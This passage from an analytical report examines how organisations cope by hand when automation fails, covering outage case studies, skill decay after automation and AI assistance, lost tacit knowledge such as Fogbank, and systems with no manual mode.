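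| Norsk Hydro, extrusion, 2019 | Company-wide computers | Manual operation and workarounds | 50% in the first days, about 85% after five weeks; Building Systems almost zero after a week | More than five weeks | Outside computer experts |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Business computers, after which the company shut the line | Ran some lines by hand, using fuel in storage | At most about 9% | 5 days to restart, 10 to normal flow | Federal agencies, security firms, relaxed trucking and fuel rules |
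| NATS, 2023 | Flight-plan processing | Typed in plans and updates | About 7.5% of flight plans | 7 hours of flight limits | The system's manufacturer; European flight control |
| Mississippi hospitals, 2026 | Health records, phones, Wi-Fi | Used paper charts and closed clinics | Perhaps 44%, judging by revenue | 9 days | Patients who could wait |
| Stryker, 2026 | Ordering, shipping and manufacturing systems | No reported manual production | About zero | Almost 3 weeks | Customers who kept ordering |

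### Why some did so much better

Much of the variation in how much work people can do by hand comes from the number of separate decisions involved. A crew at a Ukrainian substation had a handful of switches to close, and each served thousands of people. Someone typing flight plans has to handle every aircraft individually and keep up with changes to each plan, whereas a closed breaker stays closed. Airlines also file more changes during disruption as they try to avoid delays, so the work at NATS grew as the ability to do it collapsed.

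The same idea may explain why Norsk Hydro's extrusion plants were disrupted more than its smelters, though Hydro does not give this explanation itself. A smelter makes much the same metal every day, so its staff can keep the process steady by watching it more closely. An extrusion plant makes parts to order, so its staff need to know which shape to cut, how many, and for whom.

All these organisations still had most of their physical equipment. The Ukrainian breakers still worked, and their design let people override the remote controls. Colonial's pipe was sound. But the organisations sometimes lacked the separate equipment needed to do the job by hand. NATS had seven terminals that morning, so only seven people could have typed at once, however many trained typists it called in.

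Experience also mattered, though its effect is harder to separate from everything else. Colonial could run a few lines by hand because a few people remembered how. In Mississippi, some senior staff had trained on paper charts, but electronic records had replaced those decades earlier. The University of Mississippi Medical Center's *VC Notes* described the return to paper as "a steep learning curve" for many doctors, nurses and pharmacists. They learned within days, in an emergency, with colleagues nearby who knew the old way. This is mildly encouraging evidence that people can pick up a lost procedure quickly while someone is left to teach it.

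Paper helped the hospitals because a nurse can write down a patient's condition and the next nurse can read it. A printout of the morning's flight plans would have been much less useful to NATS by the afternoon. Paper works best for information that changes slowly, such as valve settings, and for records that people can start from scratch. It cannot easily replace a database that thousands of people update at once.

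Low output was also partly a choice. Blount told senators that even a one per cent chance of attackers in the pipeline's controls justified stopping it. On 13 November 2026 the US aviation regulator, the FAA, stopped flights from taking off across the country for about five hours. An update had crashed the network that connects the air traffic control system, according to CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026). The FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* describes the stop as a precaution. People might have handled some departures safely, but there was little reason to try when a repair was hours away. In a failure that lasted months, people would presumably accept more risk.

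### The scale problem

Suppose a company's 100 clerks process 1,000 orders a day by hand. The company then automates the work and grows to 10,000 orders a day. If the software fails and all 100 clerks return with no loss of skill or speed, they can process only 1,000 orders a day, a tenth of the current volume. To restore full service by hand, the company would need 1,000 clerks, plus desks and order forms for them.

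More generally, if *w* is the available workforce as a share of the old one, *p* is their pace as a share of the old pace, and volume has grown *v* times, then manual throughput is

*w* × *p* / *v*.

With half the clerks, working at 80 per cent of the old pace, the company in the example can do 4 per cent of its work by hand. Retraining can raise *p* and recruitment can raise *w*, but neither changes *v*. So the fact that a workforce ran the whole economy by hand in, say, 1960 is weaker evidence about today than it seems.

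Volume here means the number of manual actions, not the amount of output. A grid could carry ten times as much electricity through the same number of breakers without giving crews more switches to close. The formula works well for flight plans, payments or parcels, where each extra item needs its own piece of work. It works badly for pumps and breakers, which are among the things people need most urgently.

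NATS estimated that about 200 extra staff, on duty around the clock for the seven busiest months, could match 80 per cent of the automatic system at a cost of £10.75 million a year. It also expected that so many people typing at speed would make enough extra mistakes to create an unacceptable safety risk. The independent panel that reviewed the failure accepted that full manual cover was not justified, but asked NATS to look for smaller improvements.

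A tenth of normal service can provide far more than a tenth of the benefit if people do the most urgent work first. If only a quarter of the 10,000 orders are urgent, the 100 clerks can cover 40 per cent of the urgent ones. The organisations above all tried something like this. NATS exempted some priority flights from its limits, Colonial sent fuel first to places with no other supply, and the Mississippi hospitals kept their emergency departments open and closed their clinics. But staff need to know which orders are urgent, and they may not be able to look that up if the information is stored on the computer that failed.

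### Help from a working economy

NATS's engineers worked on the fault for more than four hours before they called the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft. The company estimates that it found the solution within 30 minutes, and it told the panel that NATS could not reasonably have been expected to find it alone. The phones worked, the manufacturer's experts were available, and a NATS engineer was able to drive to the site in an hour and a half. Meanwhile, the European flight-control centre held aircraft on the ground abroad so that NATS did not have to handle them.

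Colonial had even more help. The government let tanker drivers work longer hours, several states let them carry heavier loads, and the environmental regulator relaxed a fuel standard. Refineries kept running and delivered another 84 million gallons for the restart. The company also paid a $4.4 million ransom for a tool that unlocked some of its files, which is not an option when a machine breaks down. Drivers still panicked. One senator said nearly 16,000 filling stations had no fuel, and Blount described people filling rubbish bags with petrol. This happened within a week, while every other pipeline in the country was available.

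The Ukrainian crews restored power by hand on a fairly small part of the grid. E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), from the North American electricity industry's security centre, rated the effect on the power system as low, because the outage was short and hit very few of the country's consumers. The crews were also reconnecting customers to a grid that was already running. If the power stations had stopped too, closing breakers would not have restored power.

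The seven cases provide little evidence of how long people can keep going. Stryker's customers could wait three weeks for deliveries, and the Mississippi centre extended its clinic and operating hours afterwards to catch up. People could also expect the manual work to end once the computers were rebuilt, as they had to be at the shipping company Maersk in 2017. A longer failure would give organisations time to recruit, train and improvise, so their manual throughput might rise above these figures. But it would also use up the stored fuel that Colonial delivered by hand, and the refineries that replenished it are automated too.

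## How quickly do skills and procedures disappear?

When Colonial Pipeline had to run some lines by hand, it still employed a few people who remembered how. If this had happened twenty years later, those people might all have left or forgotten how.

Skills can disappear in at least three ways. People forget what they don't practise, which takes months or years. New staff never learn the old method, so the workforce loses it over decades as veterans retire. Organisations discard manuals and equipment or lose knowledge that nobody wrote down, and they may not notice until they need it. Researchers have studied forgetting far more than the other two. But the other two may matter more for recovery, because someone who has forgotten a job can usually relearn it.

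### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a plant can make the operator's job harder. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much as they can and leave operators the tasks they can't automate. Usually that means watching the controls and taking over when something goes wrong. Operators therefore have to handle the rarest and hardest cases without the routine work that used to prepare them.

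An operator who takes over from automation has to control the process by hand. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level smoothly, in a few actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and correct, so the output swings around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an operator who has only watched for years may perform like an inexperienced one. The process is probably already behaving abnormally when the operator takes over, so the operator can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from a clumsy correction.

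Operators also need to understand how the plant behaves, which they learn mainly by running it and seeing the results, and they need to know its current state. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator called in by an alarm doesn't have that time, so a takeover can go badly even if the operator has forgotten nothing.

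Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. A company could therefore automate, see its manual fallback work well for years, and wrongly conclude that it always will. Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on training.

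This was mostly an argument rather than a measurement. Operators also do not always let their skills fade. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

### What pilots remember

Airline pilots are a good test of the argument, because they once did by hand much of what the autopilot and flight computer now do. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and took away different parts of the automation. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, but only two ever practised with all the automatic flying aids switched off.

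The pilots could still fly the aeroplane by hand. During the arrival, with the aids off, they strayed off course in one of 48 assignments and missed the target speed in seven. On autopilot, they stayed on course in every assignment and missed the target speed in four. The researchers called this rustiness.

The pilots had retained the thinking skills needed for flying much less well. None of them ever practised navigating with the older radio equipment alone, and only one of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error. Most could operate the equipment, but they lost track of where they were or what came next. For example, six failed to fly the published heading after abandoning the landing.

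The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then made instruments fail. Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but only nine of 16 correctly diagnosed a faulty heading indicator. When all the airspeed readings were wrong, 15 followed them until the stall warning went off. Pilots who said they had practised dealing with puzzling instruments did no better than the rest.

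The study tested 16 pilots and had no record of how they performed before they used automation, so it can't show how much skill they had lost. But an older experiment found the same pattern. As Casner and colleagues describe it, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and then retested them. The pilots retained their control of the aircraft well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight deteriorated significantly.

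If this carries over to other work, a retired grid engineer would probably remember how to close a breaker but might struggle to work out which one to close next. Written procedures can help with the order of steps, but much less with diagnosing a fault that nobody anticipated. Bainbridge thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence.

### How fast new skills fade

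The best general estimate comes from *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills with a physical component. People who stopped using a skill lost half of what they had gained in training after about 6.5 months when measured by accuracy, about 13 months when measured by speed, and 11 months when measured by a mix of the two.

If the loss continues in a straight line, accuracy returns to its untrained level in 13 months and speed in 26. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), an earlier dissertation on the same body of research, similarly estimates that people lose their initial gains in one to two and a half years. However, a straight line probably overstates the loss at longer intervals. *Retention of Critical Procedural Skills After Simulation Training* (Legoux, Gerein and colleagues,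 2020) reviewed studies of emergency medical procedures. Skills generally declined, but in all four studies that compared performance before training with performance a year or more later, people still did better than before training.

The pilots' handling skills seem to have lasted longer than these figures would lead us to expect, probably because the pilots had learned them more thoroughly to begin with. The meta-analysis measured how quickly people lost what they had gained in initial training, while the 747 pilots had used their skills for thousands of hours. So the half-lives are a reasonable guide for somebody who takes a short course in manual operation and never uses it, but they are probably too short for somebody who did the job for 20 years.

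A year after a course, an operator may still work at a fair pace but make nearly as many mistakes as a beginner. Those mistakes can damage the plant, whereas slow work lowers manual throughput.

### Colonoscopy after AI

The most widely cited evidence of deskilling caused by modern AI, which the pilots did not use, comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards,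 a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

It is hard to believe that doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience forgot so much in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that relying on the AI made them less motivated and focused when it was off. The number of examinations also nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, after Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of examinations, below the earlier rate without it, though that difference could be chance. If the AI was helping at all, busier clinics or different patients might explain part of the fall.

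Two other studies did not find deskilling. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a rougher measure than confirmed adenomas. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3 per cent of examinations before they had AI and 27.2 per cent after it was taken away, no significant change. The seven less experienced doctors improved while they had AI, but showed no clear benefit or harm afterwards.

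*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) reports a three-year comparison of 4,712 matched patients at one centre, where the researchers installed AI in half the examination rooms. Adenoma detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this reassuring but noted that the team included developers of the AI system.

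Pedersen and colleagues suggest that their result may differ from the Polish one because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had lost it altogether. The effect may therefore wear off once the AI is gone. If so, manual fallback would work better later in a long outage than in the first few hours.

All three studies involve doctors who had recently worked without AI or were still doing so. The Polish centres, for instance, still did almost half their examinations without AI after introducing it. Nobody has tested doctors who used AI for every examination for ten years and then lost it, which would be much closer to a correlated automation failure.

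### People who never learn

Veterans who have become rusty would be relearning a manual skill, but people who start work after the automation arrives may never have learned it.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised experiment with 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two coding tasks with Trio. Half were allowed to use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

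The AI group averaged 50 per cent and the other group 67 per cent, according to the summary by Anthropic, the AI company whose fellows programme supported the work. The paper gives a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The effect is fairly large either way, at about 0.74 standard deviations. The AI group did not finish significantly faster.

The gap was largest on questions about debugging, or finding and fixing errors. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. This is a small-scale example of Bainbridge's problem, because the AI removed the minor failures from which people would have learned to handle more serious ones.

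Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the AI. Four participants who pasted in its code averaged 39 per cent. Seven who asked it only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors averaged 65 per cent, about the same as people who worked without it. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so the experiment tested what people learn in an hour rather than over a career.

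Evidence over longer periods is thinner. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of a programming practice site from 2018 to 2025 and checked which of them reached supervised contests that ban AI. The pattern is consistent with the contests' qualifying rounds selecting people who use AI alongside practice and excluding those who use it instead of practice. Two programmers who produce the same work with AI can differ in what they could do without it, so an employer may not know who could take over until the AI stops working.

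*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that national statistics track how people use existing skills much better than whether newcomers are acquiring skills. It also says that current evidence does not prove AI is eroding learning at scale.

Some simple arithmetic shows how long a workforce might keep an old skill. Suppose careers last 40 years, ages are evenly spread, and people leave only when they retire. Then *t* years after automation, the share of staff who ever did the job by hand is

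1 − *t* / 40.

The share of workers who still have the manual skill is 95 per cent after two years, half after 20 years, and zero after 40 years. Real workforces would lose the skill faster, since people change jobs and companies often automate to employ fewer of them. The people who remain are also the oldest and have gone longest without practice.

This is somewhat reassuring for work that AI has taken over recently, because nearly everyone who used to do it is still of working age, but much less so for work that ordinary automation took over in the 1980s.

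### Fogbank and knowledge that nobody wrote down

Organisations can lose a skill even when they have good reason to keep it. Fogbank is the code name of a classified material used in some US nuclear warheads, including the submarine-launched W76. The US stopped making it around 1989 but later needed more to refurbish old warheads. Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office, reported in 2009 that the nuclear weapons agency had kept few records of how to make Fogbank and that almost all the staff who knew how had retired or left. The resulting problems cost $69 million and delayed the refurbishment programme by at least a year.

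Better records might not have been enough. A 2009 article in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Nuclear Weapons Journal* explained that the new product lacked an impurity that the old one had contained, because modern cleaning removed the substance in the raw material that produced it. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have recorded the need for it.

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi developed a theory of this kind of loss in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). Tacit knowledge is what people know but have not put into words, and perhaps can't. It passes from person to person through shared work, so documents alone cannot preserve it. They argued that designing nuclear weapons relies heavily on tacit knowledge, because many later national programmes took at least as long as the first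 American one despite having access to far more information. The world could in a sense uninvent the bomb if designers stopped working and trained no successors.

But those later programmes did succeed, as MacKenzie and Spinardi recognised, so tacit knowledge can be reinvented after it is lost. The US also made Fogbank again, and by then its engineers understood the process better than its original users had.

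Fogbank is also an extreme case, because secrecy meant very few people ever knew the process and no other company made the material. Thousands of people know how to run a water pump by hand, and if one town loses its procedure, the next town probably has a similar one. A closer parallel to Fogbank is a plant with unusual equipment and a few long-serving staff who know its quirks, such as a valve that sticks in cold weather. Losing one such detail is a small problem, but a correlated failure could expose many of these losses in the same week, when the engineers who would normally track them down are busy elsewhere.

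### Relearning and retraining

People usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus showed this in the 1880s with lists of nonsense syllables, which took less time to learn again even after they seemed forgotten. The Mississippi hospital staff who went back to paper charts relearned how to use them in days. But Tatel cites research on tank crews in which simple refresher exercises often failed to restore procedures that soldiers had stopped practising.

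Employers can also call back retired staff if they can find them and the equipment has not changed too much. These retirees may be most useful as teachers, since each can operate only one control room at a time.

The number of teachers a sector needs depends partly on whether the people they train can also teach. Suppose, using invented figures, that a sector needs 10,000 manual operators and each teacher can train four people in a three-month course. If only the original *T* veterans can teach, the sector gains 4*T* operators per course. If everyone who finishes a course can teach the next one, the number of operators grows fivefold with each course.

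| Veterans at the start | Time if only veterans teach | Time if graduates also teach |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 62 years | 15 months |
| 50 | 12.5 years | 12 months |
| 500 | 15 months | 6 months |
| 2,000 | 3 months | 3 months |

If graduates can teach, the number of veterans matters little as long as there are some, and going from 50 to ten adds only three months. If graduates can't teach, about a fifth of the sector's eventual workforce must already be veterans, or the sector will wait years. Simple procedures, such as reading a gauge and setting a valve, probably belong in the right-hand column. Work that depends on judgement is closer to the middle column, because new graduates have not yet seen many things go wrong, and each round of teaching may pass on the last round's mistakes.

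Three months may also be too short for some jobs. Pedersen and colleagues mention earlier research which found that a trainee needs 325 colonoscopies to reach adequate detection in men and 539 to reach it in women. At ten a week, 325 would take about eight months and 539 about a year.

Retraining on this scale could help in an outage that lasts for months, but it would be too slow for a town with two days of water in its tower. Manual operation would have to supply enough from the start to keep people alive while others learn. Trainees also need something to practise on, and they can learn on the job only if the plant is still running by hand, even badly. Bainbridge thought a very primitive simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that people learn fast, accurate reactions only on a realistic one, which is itself a computer system.

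## Which systems have no manual mode?

Some automated systems can't be run by hand, even by people retrained to do it. The process may be too fast for a person or involve too many decisions, the site may have no room for people, or the manual equipment may have been scrapped. The reason determines what would help. For example, extra staff can help somewhat when there are too many decisions, but not when the process is faster than human reactions. Several of the systems below have more than one of these problems.

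### Too fast for a person

The X-29, an experimental American jet that first flew in 1984, is one of the clearest examples of a system with no manual mode. Most aeroplanes are stable, so if a gust lifts the nose, the airflow pushes it back down. In an unstable aeroplane such as the X-29, the lift acts, on balance, in front of the centre of gravity, so a gust that lifts the nose creates more lift at the front, which raises the nose further.

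Engineers describe this with the static margin, the distance between those two points as a share of the wing's average width from front to back. A negative margin means the aeroplane is unstable. Gera (1986), in *Dynamics and Controls Flight Testing of the X-29A Airplane*, put the X-29's margin at nearly −40 per cent, compared with −5 and −8 per cent for two earlier unstable test aircraft. In the most demanding flight conditions, a disturbance doubled in size every 140 milliseconds. If nobody corrects it, then after *t* seconds it has grown by a factor of

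2^(*t* / 0.14).

By the time a pilot reacted, a quarter of a second later, a disturbance would have grown to about three and a half times its original size. After a full second it would be about 140 times its original size, though the formula only holds while the disturbance is small. The flight computers sent up to 40 commands a second to the control surfaces, according to NASA's *X-29 Advanced Technology Demonstrator Aircraft* (2021). At that rate, a disturbance could grow by only about 13 per cent between commands.

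Pilots chose where the X-29 went, but there was no manual mode for keeping it stable, so the designers relied on spare computers. The aircraft had three digital flight computers, each with an analogue backup, and switched to the analogue set if two of the digital ones failed. NASA considered a total failure no more likely than a mechanical failure in a conventional control system. Christian Gelzer, a NASA historian, told CNN that if all three flight computers failed together, the engineers expected the aeroplane to break up before the pilot could eject.

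The two X-29s flew 422 research missions and both are now on display, so spare computers can evidently be a good substitute for manual fallback. But they work best when computers fail one at a time. A common-mode failure could disable the spares too, as could an opponent with access to every computer. The X-29's analogue backups gave some protection against a shared flaw because they did not run the digital computers' software.

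Some aircraft in ordinary service also have no manual mode. Eurofighter's *Aerodynamic Characteristics* describes the Typhoon fighter as naturally unstable and says that "it is impossible for a human to control" an aircraft of this kind unaided. Designers accept this because an unstable aircraft can turn more sharply. Better performance is a common reason for giving up a manual mode.

Solar plants have a less dramatic version of the same problem. Panels produce direct current, while the grid carries alternating current that reverses direction 100 or 120 times a second, depending on the country. An electronic device called an inverter builds a matching wave by switching the panels' current on and off thousands of times a second, and it continuously measures the grid's voltage to stay in step with it. An operator can set how much power the plant delivers, or disconnect it, but can't shape the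 wave by hand. Slower grid tasks can be manual, as some of the voltage control in Spain was before its 2025 blackout.

### Too many decisions

Connecting a telephone call is slow enough for a person to do, and for decades people did it. The caller lifted the receiver, a light came on at the exchange, and an operator asked for the number and plugged a wire into a switchboard. If the call was for another exchange, a second operator there usually completed it. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) is a study of how the American telephone company AT&T replaced these operators. With automatic switching, each turn of the caller's dial sent electrical pulses that moved selectors at the exchange until they completed the circuit.

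Connecting telephone calls by hand took a lot of labour. At peak times, an operator who took requests from callers might connect 200 to 300 calls an hour, and one who only completed connections might handle 800 to 1,000. By 1930 the US telephone industry employed nearly 190,000 operators, even though almost a third of AT&T's network already had dial service. One observer predicted that year that if AT&T kept growing at the same pace, it would soon need most of the young women in American cities.

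The work also became harder as the network grew, because the number of possible connections rises with the square of the number of subscribers. With *n* subscribers there are

*n*(*n* − 1) / 2

possible pairs, which passes a billion at about 45,000 subscribers. An operator in a big city had more exchange names to learn and more places on the switchboard to reach, and more of the calls passed through several people. A small town had little of this trouble. AT&T's last manual exchange, on California's Santa Catalina Island, lasted until June 1978, almost 60 years after the company installed its first dial telephones.

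The number of operators needed may not by itself rule out a return to manual switching. In a hypothetical city with a million phones, where one in five makes a call in the busiest hour, 800 operators could take the requests if each handled 250 an hour. If every call also needed a second operator, and each of these could handle 900 an hour, the city would need about 220 more. A city could probably find a thousand people, or several thousand to cover every shift, and it would need fewer if it allowed only urgent calls.

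Those operators would have nothing to work on, however. Feigenbaum and Gross found that switching was tied to almost everything else AT&T did, including its handsets, directories, numbering and billing. To automate it, the company had to rewire exchanges, sometimes put up new buildings, and invent a way to dial exchange names by matching letters to digits. Going back would mean undoing much of that. The skills have gone too. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross report that automation eliminated most operators' jobs, and that a decade later the women who had held them were more likely to be in lower-paid work or out of work. Modern networks also carry mostly data, which arrives in far too many pieces for anyone to route by hand.

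Card payments are harder still to do manually at today's volume. A shop's terminal sends the details through the shop's bank and a card network to the customer's bank, where software checks the balance, looks for signs of fraud and replies within a few seconds. Visa alone handles more than 200 billion payments a year, or over 6,000 a second on average. If a clerk needed one minute for each, about 380,000 clerks would have to be working at all times.

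Shops used to take card payments by pressing an imprint of the card onto a paper slip, and they phoned for approval only when the purchase was large. This was quick but let more fraud through. Banks might accept that trade-off again in a long outage, but many new cards have no raised numbers, so the old imprint machines would not work on them.

### No room for a person

In one common type of robotic grocery warehouse, thousands of plastic bins sit in deep stacks with no aisles between them. Robots run on rails across the top, lift out the bins they need and carry them to a packing station. To reach the lowest bin in a stack, they have to move every bin above it. The design saves a lot of space because people never need to walk to the goods.

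If the robots stop, staff can only get at the food by climbing onto the grid and hauling up bins one at a time. Without the database, they wouldn't know which of the thousands of bins held the flour. The robots move bins constantly, so a printed list of locations would soon be useless, as old flight plans were at NATS.

Automated container terminals have a similar layout problem with much heavier objects. Driverless vehicles carry containers between the quay and the storage yard, where automated cranes stack them. Software chooses each container's place, and fences keep people out of the vehicles' way. Many of the vehicles have no cab, so nobody can climb in and drive them. At some terminals, an operator at a desk can take over a crane by remote control. This helps when one crane gets stuck, but the remote control relies on the same network and power supply as the automation.

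A modern chip plant could not make chips manually, even with enough workers to move the silicon wafers between machines. The wafers travel in sealed pods, because a flake of skin can ruin a circuit, and vehicles on ceiling rails carry the pods. Workers in clean suits could carry them instead, as they often did in older plants with smaller wafers. But a wafer may go through hundreds of steps over two or three months, and software decides where each of thousands of pods goes next. The machines also have to position patterns to within a few billionths of a metre.

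### Equipment that no longer exists

Some systems had a manual fallback until somebody removed the equipment. Britain's copper telephone network, the Public Switched Telephone Network (PSTN), is now being withdrawn in this way and will close on 31 January 2027. Machines have connected its calls for decades, so it isn't a manual system, but it lets people communicate without electricity at home. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, explains that the exchange powers the line, so a traditional corded phone still works during a power cut at the caller's address. The digital replacement usually runs through a broadband router, which needs mains power or a battery.

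The UK's analogue phone switch-off began with more than 16 million lines to move, according to ISPreview UK. *Openreach warn 1 million analogue UK phone lines yet to make digital* (Jackson, 2026) reports that about a million were left at the end of October 2026, including roughly 300,000 business premises. The total had been 1.5 million in July. At that pace, perhaps half a million would remain at the deadline, but progress may well slow because the easy cases went first.

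Openreach, which runs most of the UK's local network, will move many of the remaining customers to a temporary line called Emergency Voice Access instead of cutting them off at once. It will keep their broadband running where technically possible (Jackson, 2026, *Openreach confirm post-January 2027 measures for UK analogue phone switch-off*). The line costs phone companies at least £35 a month wholesale, a price meant partly to discourage anyone from staying on it.

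Kelly (2026) reported on 25 November, in *Openreach issues last-ditch warning over legacy business lines*, that about 44,000 ISDN and multiline services were still active and incompatible with the emergency line. These services mostly connect business switchboards, and many support hospitals, emergency services, schools and industrial sites.

Copper lines also connect lift emergency phones, fire alarm panels, payment terminals and industrial sensors. An Openreach director told Kelly's publication that a line might go unnoticed "because nobody realizes what still depends on it". Nobody seems to have a full count of the businesses the closure would affect either. Asked for one, Ofcom replied in *Freedom of Information request* (2026) that it collects the number of lines but holds no figure for businesses. An organisation could therefore learn that it relied on one of these lines as a fallback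 only when the line stops working.

The old landline network would have been hard to keep. Suppliers no longer make its spare parts, so engineers repair it with pieces from sections that have already closed, according to the UK government's *Moving landlines to digital technologies* (2025). The network had more than 2,600 major incidents in 2024/25, which makes it a less useful fallback than it seems. Euronews' *One million UK customers at risk as end of analogue phone line* (2026) reports that the EU also wants to retire its copper networks, by 2035.

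For most households the loss probably matters little in an ordinary power cut, because Ofcom considers a mobile phone a sufficient replacement for most customers. Ofcom's 2018 guidance entitles those who depend on their landline, for example because they have no mobile signal, to a free backup that can reach the emergency services for at least an hour. An hour is enough for a blown fuse or a brief local fault, but in a day-long regional power cut the batteries run out, and mobile masts may lose power too. The copper network's power at the exchange would also have had limits, but it would have been a separate system.

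### A safe stop is not manual operation

People sometimes cite emergency stops as evidence that they remain in charge of an automated plant. A chemical plant typically has a safety system with its own sensors, logic and valves, separate from the computers that control production. If the pressure in a reactor passes a set limit, the safety system might close the feed valve and open a vent. It follows fixed rules about physical readings such as pressure, temperature and gas in the air, so it works without AI and can act even if the main controls give bad instructions.

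A safety system that shuts a plant down protects against explosions and leaks, but the plant then produces nothing. To run it by hand, operators would have to warm it up in the right order, keep several flows in proportion, notice when the mixture was drifting and coordinate with the units before and after theirs. The safety system does none of these tasks. If the plant makes chlorine for drinking water, even a safe shutdown leaves every waterworks that buys from it with limited time before its supply runs out.

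In most chemical plants, AI still only gives advice or adjusts settings on top of ordinary controls, so switching it off need not stop production. One Japanese trial shows how this could change. In 2022 the engineering company Yokogawa and the chemical maker JSR announced that an AI system had run part of a distillation plant for 35 days. It adjusted valves that operators had set themselves because older automation couldn't. Those operators could presumably take over again soon after the trial, but if the AI ran the plant for ten years, few of them might be left.

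Safety systems also protect less well against deliberate attacks than against accidents. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware that attackers had written to tamper with the plant's safety controllers.

Stopping a machine can also endanger whatever depends on it. An aircraft can't stop in flight, and some furnaces and smelters are damaged if they stand idle for long. Robotic dairy farms are another example. A cow walks into a stall when she wants milking, a reader identifies her from a tag, and a robotic arm finds her teats with a camera or laser and attaches the cups. Each cow comes two or three times a day, and one robot serves roughly 60 cows.

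If a milking robot fails, it can let go of the cow without hurting her, but she keeps producing milk. Within hours of a missed milking her udder is tight and uncomfortable, and a longer delay raises the risk of mastitis, a painful infection that can kill. The endurance time is therefore less than a day.

How well the farmer copes depends on the equipment that remains. With an old milking parlour and a generator to run it, one person can milk dozens of cows an hour. Otherwise, people have to milk by hand. At ten minutes per cow, milking a herd of 120 twice a day takes 40 hours of work, which is too much for a couple who run the farm alone. Milking once a day takes 20 hours, or ten each. That is exhausting, the cows will give less milk, and people who have never milked by hand will be slower at first. But it might keep most of the herd reasonably well until a neighbour arrives with a portable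 machine, although the neighbour will need it too if every robotic farm in the district has failed at once.

### When a missing manual mode matters less

The systems above are a selection of hard cases, so they may make automation in general look worse than it is. Plenty of automated equipment keeps its local controls, as the well pump in Braham and the Ukrainian breakers did. Designers have good reason to keep them even without disasters in mind, because technicians need to run a motor on its own to test or repair it.

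People can do without some systems that have no manual mode. Nobody needs an X-29, and people can pay with cash instead of using a card network. For each system, it makes sense to ask whether another process can meet the same need and what would limit that substitute.

| Automated system | Possible substitute | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Solar plant converters | Hydroelectric and other plants with rotating generators | Total capacity, and fuel or water |
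| Card payments | Cash, or credit from shops that know their customers | Notes in circulation, and shops' willingness to accept them |
| Digital landlines | Mobile phones, two-way radio | Power for the masts; few people own radios |
| Robotic grocery warehouse | Ordinary warehouses with shelves and staff | The stock inside the robotic warehouse is hard to reach |
| Automated container terminal | Terminals where people drive the cranes | Spare capacity, and ships already loaded for the wrong port |
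| Chip plant | Chips already in use or in store | Existing stocks, since older plants can't make the newest chips |
| Milking robots | Parlours, portable machines, hands | Labour in the first day |

Chip plants are probably the hardest of these systems to run by hand, but their lack of a manual mode is a much less urgent problem than a dairy farm's. If every advanced chip plant stopped tomorrow, computers already in use would mostly keep working for years, so people would have time to rebuild the plants or redesign products around simpler chips. A dairy farmer whose milking machines stopped would need another way to milk the cows by evening.

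Substitutes also have to be available when people need them, with roughly enough capacity. An ordinary container terminal can take a few diverted ships, but not all of a large port's traffic. Substitutes are usually older, less efficient processes, so companies have a steady reason to close them. Ofcom can reasonably tell a customer who loses a landline to use a mobile, and people whose mobiles failed could once rely on copper lines. After January 2027, almost no one in the UK will have a copper line to fall back on.

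## How is a dead power grid restarted?

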